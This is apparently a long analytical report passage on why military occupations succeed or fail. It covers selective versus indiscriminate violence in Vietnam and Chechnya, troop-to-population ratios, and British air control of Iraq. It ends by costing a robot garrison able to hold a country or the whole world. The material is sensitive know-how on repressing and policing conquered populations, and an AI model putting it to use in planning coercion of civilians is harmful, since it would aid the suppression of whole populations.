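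Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru was sceptical of the Americans' democratic reforms, but he wrote that without the Americans, Soviet forces might have entered Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, and divided the country. Stalin had probably already given up on Japan, but Yoshida's fear helped the Americans. It helped them especially after 1947, when they turned from democratic reform to building an ally against the Soviet Union and many Japanese became disillusioned with them.

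The Americans occupied Haiti to keep Germany away from the approaches to the Panama Canal and to protect the money of American bondholders. Neither aim gave Haitians much reason to welcome them. The Americans ruled through local politicians whom many Haitians saw as puppets. Smedley Butler, a senior marine officer, said "our candidates always win" and described how his men ran an election in one district for a candidate nobody liked. They found 400 people who would vote for him, announced the opening of the polls five minutes beforehand, and closed them once the 400 had voted.

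Elections like this one gave Washington obedient officials but did not create institutions that Haitians had reason to keep. The Americans left in 1934, when no foreign rival threatened Haiti and conditions there were getting worse.

### Other explanations for Germany and Japan

A shared enemy is only one possible reason the occupations of Germany and Japan went well. Willard-Foster (2009) points out in *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender* that people who cite them as models often overlook the first months, when the United States was ready to coerce anyone who resisted. If that readiness kept the peace, Germans and Japanese may have complied at first because they expected punishment for resisting, and only later because they feared the Soviet Union.

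The Americans were also well prepared. According to *From War to Peace* (2018), the State Department began planning for the defeat and occupation of Germany and Japan in early 1941, before the United States entered the war. The army later sent future administrators to universities to study the two countries' languages, history and culture. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Architects of Occupation* describes the historian Barnes's argument that Japan's transformation could be repeated only after a total war, in a devastated country that accepted its occupation.

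The occupation of France after 1815 is a problem for Edelstein's account because it succeeded without any shared outside threat. Marcum (2015) offers another explanation in *To Dictate the Peace*. He argues that an occupier mainly has to influence local leaders, who will suffer politically at home for doing what it wants. The occupier should therefore make them either accept or refuse its terms, which separates leaders who merely dislike the terms from those who will never accept them. Marcum says the Americans did this in Japan, where politicians resisted the new constitution, economic stabilisation and rearmament. His explanation fits the imposed governments discussed earlier, but it is harder to get ministries to carry out an occupier's terms than to get a cabinet to sign them.

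### How far to trust the counts

Edelstein says he has too few cases for a standard test of whether chance could explain his results. He also knew how each occupation had ended when he judged the three conditions. He concedes that success can produce the conditions as well as result from them, since people are more likely to value and trust an occupier who is doing well.

Some of his judgments could easily have gone the other way. He counts Austria's neutrality in 1955 as a success for the Western powers and a failure for the Soviet Union, although each side had kept Austria out of the other's bloc without bringing it into its own. Austria did, however, adopt the democracy and open economy that the West wanted. In South Korea he records a shared fear of the Soviet Union because many politicians felt it, though the public was more sceptical.

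A bigger problem is that all seven cases with a shared outside threat come from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Most of the successes among them also had industrial economies or a population exhausted by war. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

Other researchers list many more occupations. Marcum counts 137 from 1815 to 2003 that resulted from wars between states. *Concluding Conquest*, a study of why occupations end, identifies 42 between 1945 and 2014, while Edelstein has only 14 that began in 1945 or later. A Columbia University web profile of Simon Collard-Wexler, a doctoral student working on resistance to occupation, puts the total since 1900 at more than 160. Edelstein's percentages therefore describe one fairly narrow kind of occupation.

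He also does not measure military superiority. Nearly every occupier on his list had it at the start, so the data cannot show whether a bigger lead would have helped. They do make it hard to believe that superiority alone is enough, at least for an occupier who cares about the cost.

### Imposing democracy

Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power changed another country's regime. On average, these countries became no more democratic than similar countries that had been left alone. Holding elections and building new institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic or social divisions, and had some experience of representative government.

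Downes and Monten report in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that democracies had no better record than dictatorships at establishing democracy through regime change, and that the United States did no better than other democracies. Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. Belgium and the Netherlands became democracies again in 1945, but the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had driven out. Japan and West Germany had industrial economies and little ethnic division. Poor, weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

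Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds this persuasive but thinks the evidence on institution-building is less clear. Efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy when the researchers used all their data, but a much weaker one when they compared each country only with similar ones. The second comparison is fairer, because foreign powers may choose unusually hard or easy places to intervene. Peceny also notes that the data omit peace settlements such as the one in Bosnia, and countries such as El Salvador, where the United States pressed an ally to liberalise without removing its leader. Including these cases might make intervention look better, though including failed attempts to overthrow governments might make it look worse.

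### Iraq and Afghanistan

Edelstein predicted in 2004 that the occupation of Iraq would probably fail because it met none of his three conditions for success. Many Iraqis had never wanted it, the main threats came from inside the country, and few people trusted the Americans to leave behind an independent government.

By July 2013, according to Downes and Monten, the war had killed about 4,500 American military personnel and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. They put its financial cost at over $4.5 trillion, including interest and long-term care for veterans. Yet Iraq was barely more democratic than before the invasion. American troops left at the end of 2011 but returned to help fight the jihadist group Islamic State after it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014. Iraqi forces retook the city in 2017.

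The United States got some of what it wanted. Saddam's regime never came back, Iraq has not invaded its neighbours as he did, and it has continued to hold elections. But parties and militias close to Iran have strongly influenced its governments, and in 2020 its parliament voted for foreign troops to leave. A mixed result is arguable, since Edelstein gives occupiers some credit for achieving lesser goals, but failure is more consistent with his verdict on the first occupation of Cuba. He counted that occupation as a failure because the Americans had to return four years later, and they returned to Iraq within three years, after spending far more.

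Afghanistan is easier to classify as a failure, because the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Adding Iraq and Afghanistan to the 2004 list would bring the failures to 15 and leave the successes at seven. Edelstein's prediction about Iraq was correct but fairly safe, since 12 of his 16 occupations outside the group at the end of the Second World War had failed.

### What a conqueror with AI could offer

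A conqueror with advanced AI and cheap robots could probably offer help with rebuilding, the first of Edelstein's conditions, by repairing power stations and running hospitals at little cost. But people who want help may still want the occupiers to leave. The occupations of the Rhineland after 1918 and of the Soviet zone of Austria both failed, even though both places needed help.

A state strong enough to defeat every other would have more trouble with the second condition, a shared outside threat, which has the best record of the three, because the conquered would have no rival state left to fear. In 1945 many West Germans and Japanese could regard the Americans as protection against the Soviet Union, but here the greatest danger to the conquered would be the conqueror itself. It might invent or exaggerate an enemy, but that would work only if people believed in the threat.

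A promise to leave would also be harder to believe, because other states could not punish the conqueror for breaking it and allies could not make the conqueror keep it. If robots made the occupation cheap, the conqueror's own taxpayers would have less reason to demand that it end. The conqueror could hand over police robots district by district, much as the Allies returned southern Italy, but local people would need a way to check that it could not take the robots back.

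However, an occupier needs these conditions mainly because they give it more time, by reducing resistance and keeping its own public patient. Machines might provide the same time by saving money and soldiers' lives. On Edelstein's measure, those savings would turn some failures into successes, possibly including Egypt. They would help less in remaking a country's institutions. The United States occupied Haiti for 19 years with only about 2,000 troops, but still left no stable government behind.

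## Whether harsher force ends resistance or feeds it

Edelstein's list of occupations does not show whether the failed occupiers were too brutal or not brutal enough. Studies of counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat armed groups that hide among civilians, offer better evidence because researchers can compare villages that an army treated differently in the same war.

### Who gets punished

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes whoever lives near the rebels or belongs to the same group. Selective violence deters people from joining a rebellion because those who stay out are safe. Indiscriminate violence removes that reason to stay neutral, because people may be punished whether or not they rebel.

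In the earlier inequality, the effect of a threat depends on (p − q) × h, the extra harm a person risks by disobeying. Suppose an army kills 10 percent of the guerrillas each year but only 0.1 percent of the villagers who stay at home. A young man who stays out of the war lowers his yearly risk of death by almost ten percentage points. If the army starts shelling villages and kills 12 percent of the people in them each year, he is safer with the guerrillas. Now p − q is −0.02, and a harsher punishment would make joining them more attractive.

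Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, notes that rebels may stage attacks in places they do not fully control, so that the army's reprisals fall on people who might otherwise have supported the government. Kalyvas thinks armies punish the wrong people largely because they do not know who the rebels are.

He cites more than a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which collective punishment provoked more violence. Some evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. After German tanks razed Liakhovo, a village in occupied Russia, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74, but the partisans had split their existing bands because large groups had become too dangerous. The historian Alexander Hill concludes that German repression held down partisan violence there until the autumn of 1943, when Germany was visibly losing the war. Interviews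 with former rebels can also mislead, because they leave out people who considered joining but stayed home.

### Bombing in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, an American computer program combined answers to 169 questions about each South Vietnamese hamlet into a security score from 1 to 5. It rounded the score to the nearest whole number before printing it, and air force planners used the printed number when choosing targets. A hamlet scoring 2.49 therefore appeared as a 2, and aircraft were more likely to bomb it than a nearly identical hamlet scoring 2.51, which appeared as a 3.

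Dell and Querubin (2017) used these cut-offs in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* to estimate the effects of bombing. The table gives their estimates for an increase from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village had a squad of Viet Cong (communist) guerrillas | +27 |
| Viet Cong's political branch was active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
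| Local government collected taxes | −25 |
| People had access to a primary school | −16 |
| People took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

On average, 38 percent of the villages had a guerrilla squad, so the first effect is very large. The bombing also led to more bombing, because it made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next scores.

The comparison is convincing because the hamlets on either side of a cut-off were similar beforehand. During a trial in 1969, when the program calculated scores but nobody circulated them, falling below a cut-off had no effect. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that the guerrillas had simply moved in from neighbouring villages. Their results apply best to hamlets that planners might or might not have bombed, and less well to places the Viet Cong completely controlled.

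Tax collection and schooling measure control more directly than a count of attacks would. The South Vietnamese government lost taxes and schools, failing at both extraction and administration. Few villagers left, although some American strategists had hoped that bombing would at least drive them into the cities, where the government could watch them.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets along the boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower and raids on one side, while the Marines placed troops in villages and ran development programmes on the other. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of the Americans and their own government. The two services may have differed in other ways, and the comparison does not show that having the Marines there was better than having no foreign troops.

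### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall found the opposite effect in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia where Russian troops were fighting separatist and Islamist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005. Most came from a base where soldiers fired at random times to make movement dangerous for the rebels. The rest came from a base where, according to witnesses and court cases, soldiers often fired by accident or because they were drunk.

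He paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, matching them on features such as population, poverty, altitude, and earlier rebel attacks and Russian raids. He then counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Attacks therefore fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages, which is 24 percent of their average before the strikes.

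Lyall suggests that villagers who blame the rebels for drawing fire on their village may press them to stop, or form militias to keep them out. He found no rise in attacks in neighbouring villages, which suggests that the rebels had not moved their attacks elsewhere. They also did not seem to be delaying revenge, since a first attack was most likely within two weeks of a strike and became steadily less likely after that.

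A blog post at Duck of Minerva questions whether the artillery fire was truly random. Lyall's matching partly answers this, though it cannot account for what only Russian officers knew. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) raises the more important objection that a brief, local fall in attacks does not show that indiscriminate violence works as a strategy. Lyall himself warns against using 90-day results to predict who will win a war.

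The shelling also achieved little for the number of people it killed. Lyall estimates that it prevented about 81 attacks and saved about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen. The strikes killed at least 265 people, almost four for each life saved. His data do not show whether the surviving villagers paid taxes, informed on rebels or obeyed officials.

### Comparing whole wars

Other studies compare entire wars, which shows who won but makes causes harder to identify. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States usually defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Armies with more vehicles relative to their size were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson argue that soldiers on foot had to deal with residents and learned to tell insurgents from civilians, while soldiers in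 vehicles had little contact with residents and later punished the wrong people.

Vehicles spread during the same century as nationalism, radio and the collapse of European empires, so their effect is hard to isolate. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in wars between 1989 and 2016. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that American armoured units had lower civilian casualty rates than units on foot or in lighter vehicles, perhaps because protected crews have more time to decide whether to shoot. These findings weaken the claim that vehicles lead to indiscriminate killing, but they do not show whether mechanised armies are more likely to lose.

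RAND's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) compares insurgencies that began and ended in that period and concludes that "repression wins phases, but usually not cases." RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) finds that popularity mattered less than tangible support, such as recruits, weapons, money and shelter. When the insurgents had one but not the other, tangible support predicted the outcome. So an unpopular government can defeat even a popular rebellion if it cuts off the rebels' supplies.

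*Paths to Victory* (2013) extended the comparison to 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010, with data on nearly 300 factors for each. In a piece for The Strategist, *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), its lead author, Christopher Paul, stresses the government's commitment, its ability to outmatch the insurgents and its success in reducing their tangible support.

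The balance of good and bad practices correctly sorted all 30 of the earlier cases into wins and losses, but a perfect fit is weaker evidence when researchers judge the practices already knowing who won. Governments may also turn to repression because they are losing, which would make repression look less effective than it is.

Hazelton (2021) argues in *Bullets Not Ballots* that governments won famous victories over insurgents in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman and El Salvador by using force against civilians and buying off rival elites, not by making democratic reforms. She thinks accounts that credit good government for these victories are mostly wrong. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, the force served to control civilians, cut the insurgents' supplies and wear down their fighters, while the deals with elites brought in people who could provide soldiers and information.

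Because Hazelton chose successes, her main cases cannot show that force distinguishes successful campaigns from failed ones. France used a great deal of force in Algeria and still lost the country. Her argument is stronger against the belief that reform is necessary for success. It also offers limited encouragement to a foreign conqueror, because she stresses that outside powers have little influence over the tactics of the local elites they support.

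### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Lyall counted attacks over three months, while Dell and Querubin followed the effects on local government as bombing continued. Fear could keep rebels quiet for a few months while the government continues to lose schools and taxpayers.

Outside support probably mattered too. Lyall expects rebels who depend on their neighbours to listen when those neighbours beg them to stop. Chechen fighters mostly belonged to village groups, so the people under fire knew them personally. North Vietnam supported the Viet Cong, who could therefore ignore such pleas more easily.

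The size of the population affects how much fear an army can create. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, an area the size of New Jersey, facing an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters at first and no more than 750 by 2005. South Vietnam had well over ten times as many people as Chechnya. The Americans dropped about 500 pounds of explosives there for every inhabitant, but could not use most of it against the particular people who had helped the guerrillas. In the earlier model, a ruler prevents a large revolt only if he can keep the risk of punishment high no matter how many people resist.

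The political scientist Yuri Zhukov found a pattern consistent with that model in data from Chechnya between 2000 and 2012 and from 71 other countries. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II*, his results suggest that governments do worst when they use enough repression to anger people but not enough to disable the rebels. The pattern may arise partly because governments use more violence where they already expect trouble. A ruler cannot know in advance how much repression is enough, and he may create many new enemies before he reaches that level.

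Better information could make much of the violence against civilians unnecessary. An army that knows who planted a bomb can arrest him and spare his village, which makes punishment more likely for rebels and less likely for innocent people. Without that knowledge, an army may try to separate the population from the rebels by moving everyone.

Driving people out weakens a rebellion only if they end up somewhere the rebels cannot reach them. In South Vietnam's Dinh Tuong province, massive shelling pushed villagers into government camps, and the Viet Cong lost the people who had fed and hidden them. But during the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the 1980s, millions of Afghans fled to Pakistan and Iran, and the resistance recruited in the camps in Pakistan.

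### Whether machines would remove the limit of will

A great power may withdraw from a country that its army could still hold. Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) explains this by an asymmetry of interests. The insurgents are fighting for their country and perhaps their lives, but they cannot invade the great power, so it has no reason to mobilise everything it has. They can win without defeating its army if they keep imposing losses until its politicians decide that the war is not worth fighting.

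In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom argues that democracies cannot be as brutal as victory may require. Educated citizens object both to their own soldiers' deaths and to atrocities, and a government that needs them as conscripts and taxpayers has to listen. Heavy firepower tends to save soldiers but kill more civilians, while careful searches on foot tend to do the reverse. By 1960 France had badly weakened the armed rebellion inside Algeria, but it gave up the country in 1962.

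Robots could loosen both constraints. They could search a house without risking a soldier, and they could wait longer before shooting because they would have no crew to protect. An occupying government that needed no conscripts would also depend less on the young people and parents most likely to oppose the war. The insurgents Mack describes would have far fewer ways to hurt that government. They might attack its home country instead, or kill local people who worked for it, as gunmen did in Iraq.

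The United States has already tried substituting machines for soldiers. Dell and Querubin observe that it relied so heavily on air power in Vietnam partly because sending ground troops was unpopular. The bombing took the place of some infantry but strengthened the guerrillas. American drone strikes in Pakistan began in 2004 and continued for more than a decade, with almost no American deaths. One data set that Dell and Querubin cite suggests that a quarter of the people killed were civilians. The strikes killed many militants but did not provide a way to govern the areas under surveillance, such as by collecting taxes or running courts.

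Moral objections at home might also fade if no soldiers came back to describe what they had done. But an occupier that can use machines to stay indefinitely still has to find the people who resist it and get useful work out of the rest.

### Killing or expelling the population

A ruler without such restraints can secure territory permanently by removing the people who resist, along with everyone around them. Around the end of the Second World War, about 12 million Germans fled or were driven from Eastern Europe. Poles settled the land that Poland had gained from Germany, and the new rulers never faced a German rebellion there.

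Expelling or murdering a society gives the ruler territory but very little political control, because the society no longer does anything for him. He has achieved denial in the crudest way, but he has no local government to align with his wishes, no people to administer and no institutions to transform.

The distinction matters less when a ruler removes people temporarily to make them give in. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, British troops burned farms and held civilians in camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and many thousands of black Africans died. The Boer commanders surrendered. Britain then needed someone to govern the white population, and in 1910 Louis Botha, a former Boer general, became the first prime minister of the Union of South Africa. He brought South Africa into the First World War on Britain's side, so Britain got the policy it wanted, but through a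 deal with the men it had defeated.

A threat to kill or expel people can also make them obey but, like any other threat, only if they believe that obeying will save them. A ruler who could easily defeat every community might not care whether they believed it, but then each territory he acquired would be empty.

Expulsion also requires somewhere to send people. In 1944 Stalin deported almost half a million Chechens and Ingush, a neighbouring people, to Central Asia, where a great many died. The North Caucasus was quieter without them, but Soviet police still had to guard and administer the survivors in exile. After Moscow let them return in 1957, the Chechens rebuilt their society, and in 1994 they were at war with Russia. A state that ruled the whole world would face Stalin's problem with every expulsion, because the people it expelled would still be under its rule.

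## How many soldiers it takes to hold a country, and whether robots could replace them

A ruler who leaves a conquered population in place has to police it. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule goes back to Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, although he never stated it as one. Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, argued that the size of the force should depend on how many people live in a country rather than on how many guerrillas it contains, because most of the force guards the population and keeps it apart from the insurgents. He then compared past operations, including these:

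| Operation | Force | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the first months | US Constabulary | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, early 1990s | About 20,000 UN troops and police | 2.2 |
| Punjab, early 1990s | About 115,000 Indian troops and police | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 American troops | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | More than 111,000 troops and police | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | About 32,000 troops and police | 20 |

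For comparison, the United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people at the time.

Only Malaya and Northern Ireland reached 20 per thousand inhabitants, and the British had to sustain that ratio in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. Quinlivan called his cases illustrations rather than proof. He also counted inconsistently. The Malayan figure includes the local police, but the Cambodian one leaves out about 60,000 Cambodian police whom the UN supervised. Adding them would raise Cambodia's ratio to nearly 9.

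In Malaya, police made up almost two-thirds of the force of 111,000, and most of them were local recruits. Britain reached 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants because tens of thousands of people in Malaya were willing to work for it. A conqueror without local recruits would have had to send the whole force from home.

Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reports that later studies generally agree that larger forces go with better results. The Institute for Defense Analyses found this for troops per inhabitant in 41 conflicts. The Dupuy Institute instead compared the two sides' numbers in 83 cases, and found that governments with more than ten times as many personnel as the insurgents nearly always won. That result is less useful for planning than it seems, since a government may have reached that ratio by already persuading most of the insurgents to stop fighting.

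Foreign troops seem to achieve less. In 2017 RAND reported that they help a partner government avoid defeat and make a negotiated settlement more likely, but do not raise its chance of outright victory, however many are sent. This may differ from the findings on troops per inhabitant because those counts often include local forces, who speak the language and cannot withdraw to another country.

### The arithmetic

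By the rule of 20 personnel per 1,000 people, holding a country of 31 million, roughly Venezuela's population, would take 620,000 personnel. Downes and O'Rourke cited an estimate that invading Venezuela would take at least 50,000 troops, or about 1.6 per 1,000 people. Holding 7.9 billion people, roughly everyone outside the United States, would take 158 million personnel.

An army also needs more soldiers than it deploys, because soldiers need time at home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that soldiers on six-month tours get a year at home if a third of the army is deployed at any time, and two years if a fifth is. Keeping 620,000 soldiers in the country would therefore take an army of about 1.9 million with a third deployed, or 3.1 million with a fifth. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are too populous for outsiders to stabilise.

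Some occupiers managed with far fewer troops. The 450,000 Americans who first occupied Japan amounted to about 6 for every 1,000 Japanese, while the rule would have required more than 1.4 million. In Germany, the Constabulary had one member for every 450 civilians, which Quinlivan judges entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market. At that rate, a country of 31 million would need only 69,000. But the Americans in Japan governed through working ministries, and neither country had an insurgency. The number of troops an occupier needs can therefore vary about ninefold, depending largely on how many people resist and how many local police will work for the occupier.

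The annual cost of a garrison is

C = N × f × k

where N is the population, f is the number of personnel per inhabitant and k is the yearly cost of each one. Suppose k is $100,000, which is probably low for a rich country's soldier serving abroad. Holding 31 million people at 20 per 1,000 would then cost $62 billion a year. Holding 7.9 billion would cost $15.8 trillion, about half the annual output of the United States.

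### Britain's air control of Iraq

After the First World War, Britain had 102,000 troops in Iraq at a cost of £30 million a year, according to Walters, a British air force officer writing after the 2003 invasion. The British government could not afford this total, which works out to about £294 a year per soldier.

Winston Churchill, the minister for war and air, wanted to replace most of the garrison with machines. In February 1920, according to the historian Omissi, he asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, whether he could hold the country with aircraft and as few as 14,000 British and Indian troops. Trenchard was keen. The RAF was two years old, and the army and navy wanted to break it up.

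A revolt began that summer, before anyone had tried the scheme. Britain still had about 60,000 troops in Iraq, which had roughly three million people, so the garrison was almost exactly the size recommended by the later rule. It barely held the country against tribes that fielded about 131,000 men at their peak, and Britain had to send some 29,000 reinforcements. Corum's *Air Control* puts the cost of British military operations at £40 million and the dead at more than 1,000 soldiers and an estimated 8,450 rebels.

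The RAF took command in Iraq in October 1922 with eight squadrons of aircraft, four companies of armoured cars, four battalions of troops and 15,000 local irregulars. The annual bill fell to between £3 million and £4 million. Air control accounts for only part of this drop, since spending had already fallen to about £18 million a year by early 1920. Some of the remaining cost also moved to India, which paid for the Indian brigades that stayed, and to Iraq, whose revenues supported the local forces.

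Air power worked well for punishing a village for something its people could stop doing. It stopped tribes from raiding caravans, and in Iraq the British also bombed tribes that refused to pay tax. Corum reports that tax payments reached a satisfactory level once people understood that the British were serious. In Aden in 1933, the threat of bombing was enough to make Yemeni raiders return stolen livestock and hostages.

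In 1937, Charles Portal, who commanded British forces in Aden, described the most careful version of the method. A political officer flew in, told the tribe's leader what the government demanded and gave him ten days to comply. If he refused, the villagers had to leave with their animals, and aircraft bombed the empty village to keep them out until they tired of living elsewhere. One such blockade lasted two months and killed three people, who had tried to take apart an unexploded bomb. People who obeyed could go home unharmed, so q, the chance of being harmed after obeying, was low.

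In practice, the bombing was often cruder. Pilots on India's North-West Frontier sometimes bombed without warning, and 102 of the 182 bombs dropped there in November 1928 missed the target villages. The effects also wore off. Corum describes tribes that stopped raiding after they were bombed, then started again about a year later.

Air control worked much worse against people determined to fight. Walters writes that aircraft bombed the headquarters of Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader, and that he fled to Persia. But Corum says months of RAF bombing had no noticeable effect on the morale of Mahmud and his followers, and that it took three years of operations by aircraft and ground columns to force him out. When Mahmud returned in 1930, the British banned the bombing of villages because the bombing would win him support.

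Air control was harder still in towns, where Trenchard doubted that aircraft could clear crowds without killing people indiscriminately. When Arabs in Palestine revolted in 1936, Britain sent thousands of troops and ended air control there. Portal himself recommended air control mainly for places that the government hardly administered. He thought aircraft should support the army in places where courts and police already worked, since the guilty and the innocent lived side by side there. British aircraft had replaced the punitive expedition, in which soldiers marched in, burned a village and left, but they could not do the work of police.

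### What robots can do on the ground

A ground robot can at least enter a street and stop at a door. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, has used more of them in war than anyone had before. Its ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) gives a typical load as 200 to 300 kilograms.

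Supplying a garrison takes many people, so this is a real saving. The rest of a garrison's work is a mixture of jobs, and robots are much better at some than at others:

- Patrol: drones can watch a road for hours, and ground robots can drive along it. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, told CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* that robots can carry out patrols. A human patrol also talks to shopkeepers and notices who has stopped greeting it.
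- Guarding: this is the robots' strongest case after supply. Ukrainian officers say that one remotely controlled vehicle with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, as Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports. It went for maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.
- Checkpoints: someone has to inspect papers, open bags and decide whom to let through. None of this is among the jobs that The Insider's *Robots in arms* lists for Ukraine's ground robots. Cameras and scanners can help, and Israel has put remotely controlled weapons at some West Bank checkpoints.
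- Searches: Ukraine still relies on soldiers to clear urban buildings, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Searching an occupied home is harder, because the searcher has to open cupboards and lift floorboards without hurting the family.
- Arrest: in April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without any infantry. Those soldiers chose to surrender. If a suspect sits down and refuses to move, an armed robot can shoot him or leave him there, but it cannot yet do what Schelling's policeman does and march him to jail.
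- Crowd control: Ukrainian developers have fitted ground robots with missiles and mortars, which are useless for dispersing a crowd that the ruler does not want to massacre. An occupier could fit tear gas or water cannon instead, but a machine would still have to tell a stone-thrower from the person beside him.

A robot that can only shoot can't undo a mistake the way a policeman can release a man he wrongly detained. It will also either leave a good deal of disobedience unpunished or kill people for minor offences.

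Even in Ukraine, robots have not replaced the infantry. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* concludes that foot soldiers are more important than ever for holding ground. A commander quoted in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) said that robots let fewer soldiers do the work, but that people still had to provide judgment and control.

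### Breakdowns, jamming and sabotage

One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions Russian drones and rough ground stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. An occupier who had already beaten the enemy's army would face fewer drones and could use better roads. But insurgents can buy drones too, and a garrison's robots have to drive the same streets every day, so attackers can learn where to wait for them.

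A remotely controlled robot also depends on its radio link. Kirichenko says ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, but the Lowy Institute counts communications among their main weaknesses. Greater autonomy would help a robot keep working when it lost contact, but it would also mean letting the robot decide alone whom to shoot.

Robots also need repairs. Ukraine's workshops are on its own soil, near the front, and staffed by people who want Ukraine to win. War on the Rocks points out that an army fighting abroad would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it. It could hire local mechanics instead, but they would be well placed to sabotage the robots.

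### What a robot garrison would cost

Nobody has estimated what a robot garrison would cost, and Ukraine's spending is little help in working it out. News Anyway reports that Ukraine spent about $330 million on more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jamming systems early in 2026. That is less than $2,000 each, but the average mixes small flying drones with much larger vehicles.

Assume instead that a ground robot costs $50,000, does the work of one soldier and comes in two versions. The first, which resembles today's machines, lasts a year, costs $10,000 a year to run, and needs one operator or mechanic for every five robots. If each person still costs $100,000 a year, the total is $80,000 per robot per year. Suppose these robots can fill half the posts in a garrison.

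The second robot is much better. It lasts five years, needs one person for every 50 robots and can fill nine posts in ten. It costs $17,000 a year in total, including $5,000 in running costs.

| | People only | Today's robots, half the posts | Better robots, nine posts in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed to hold 31 million | 620,000 | 372,000 | 73,000 |
| Annual cost | $62 billion | $56 billion | $16 billion |
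| People needed to hold 7.9 billion | 158 million | 95 million | 19 million |
| Annual cost | $15.8 trillion | $14.2 trillion | $4.0 trillion |

Today's robots would reduce the number of people needed much more than they would reduce the cost. That might be enough for a government whose voters care mainly about casualties, and some operators could work from their home country. With better robots, holding a hostile country would take about 2.4 people per 1,000 inhabitants, close to what the Americans used in Germany when hardly anyone was fighting them.

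These figures depend heavily on the assumption that one robot replaces one soldier. A robot does not sleep, so one machine on guard might replace three or four soldiers working in shifts. But a soldier can guard a gate in the morning, search a house in the afternoon and arrest someone that night. An occupier might need several kinds of robot to replace him, or might still need soldiers to make arrests.

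The number of machines would also be enormous. Ukraine's target for 2026 was 50,000 ground robots, and one manufacturer told CEPA that replacing most of the country's front-line soldiers would take 150,000 to 200,000 a year. Garrisoning the whole world would take 142 million of the better robots. Replacing them every five years would require building 28 million a year, more than 500 times Ukraine's target.

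Sabotage could undo the savings. A robot of the first kind is cheaper than a soldier only if it lasts at least eight or nine months, and one of the second kind has to last at least six or seven. If people burned or stole the robots faster than that, soldiers would be cheaper. Even without destroying a robot, anyone who can get close enough can paint over its cameras, and the occupier then has to find out who did it.

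## Why conquerors needed local officials, and whether AI could replace them

A garrison can keep order, but somebody else has to assess taxes, hand out rations and run the waterworks. Conquerors have usually left that work to the officials of the society they defeated. In 1972 the historian Ronald Robinson built a theory around this reliance. He argued that local allies helped Europeans build their empires, that local officials and chiefs kept the empires running, and that colonial rule ended when these people changed sides or the rulers could find no more of them.

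British India is the best-known example. Around 1900 its senior civil service had about a thousand members, nearly all of them British, for some 300 million people. Even counting the roughly 70,000 British soldiers, there was only about one British official or soldier for every 4,000 Indians. Indians did almost all the rest of the work, as clerks, tax collectors, policemen and soldiers. By early 1946, when Indian sailors mutinied in Bombay, British leaders could no longer be sure that Indians would keep doing this work, and Britain left the following year.

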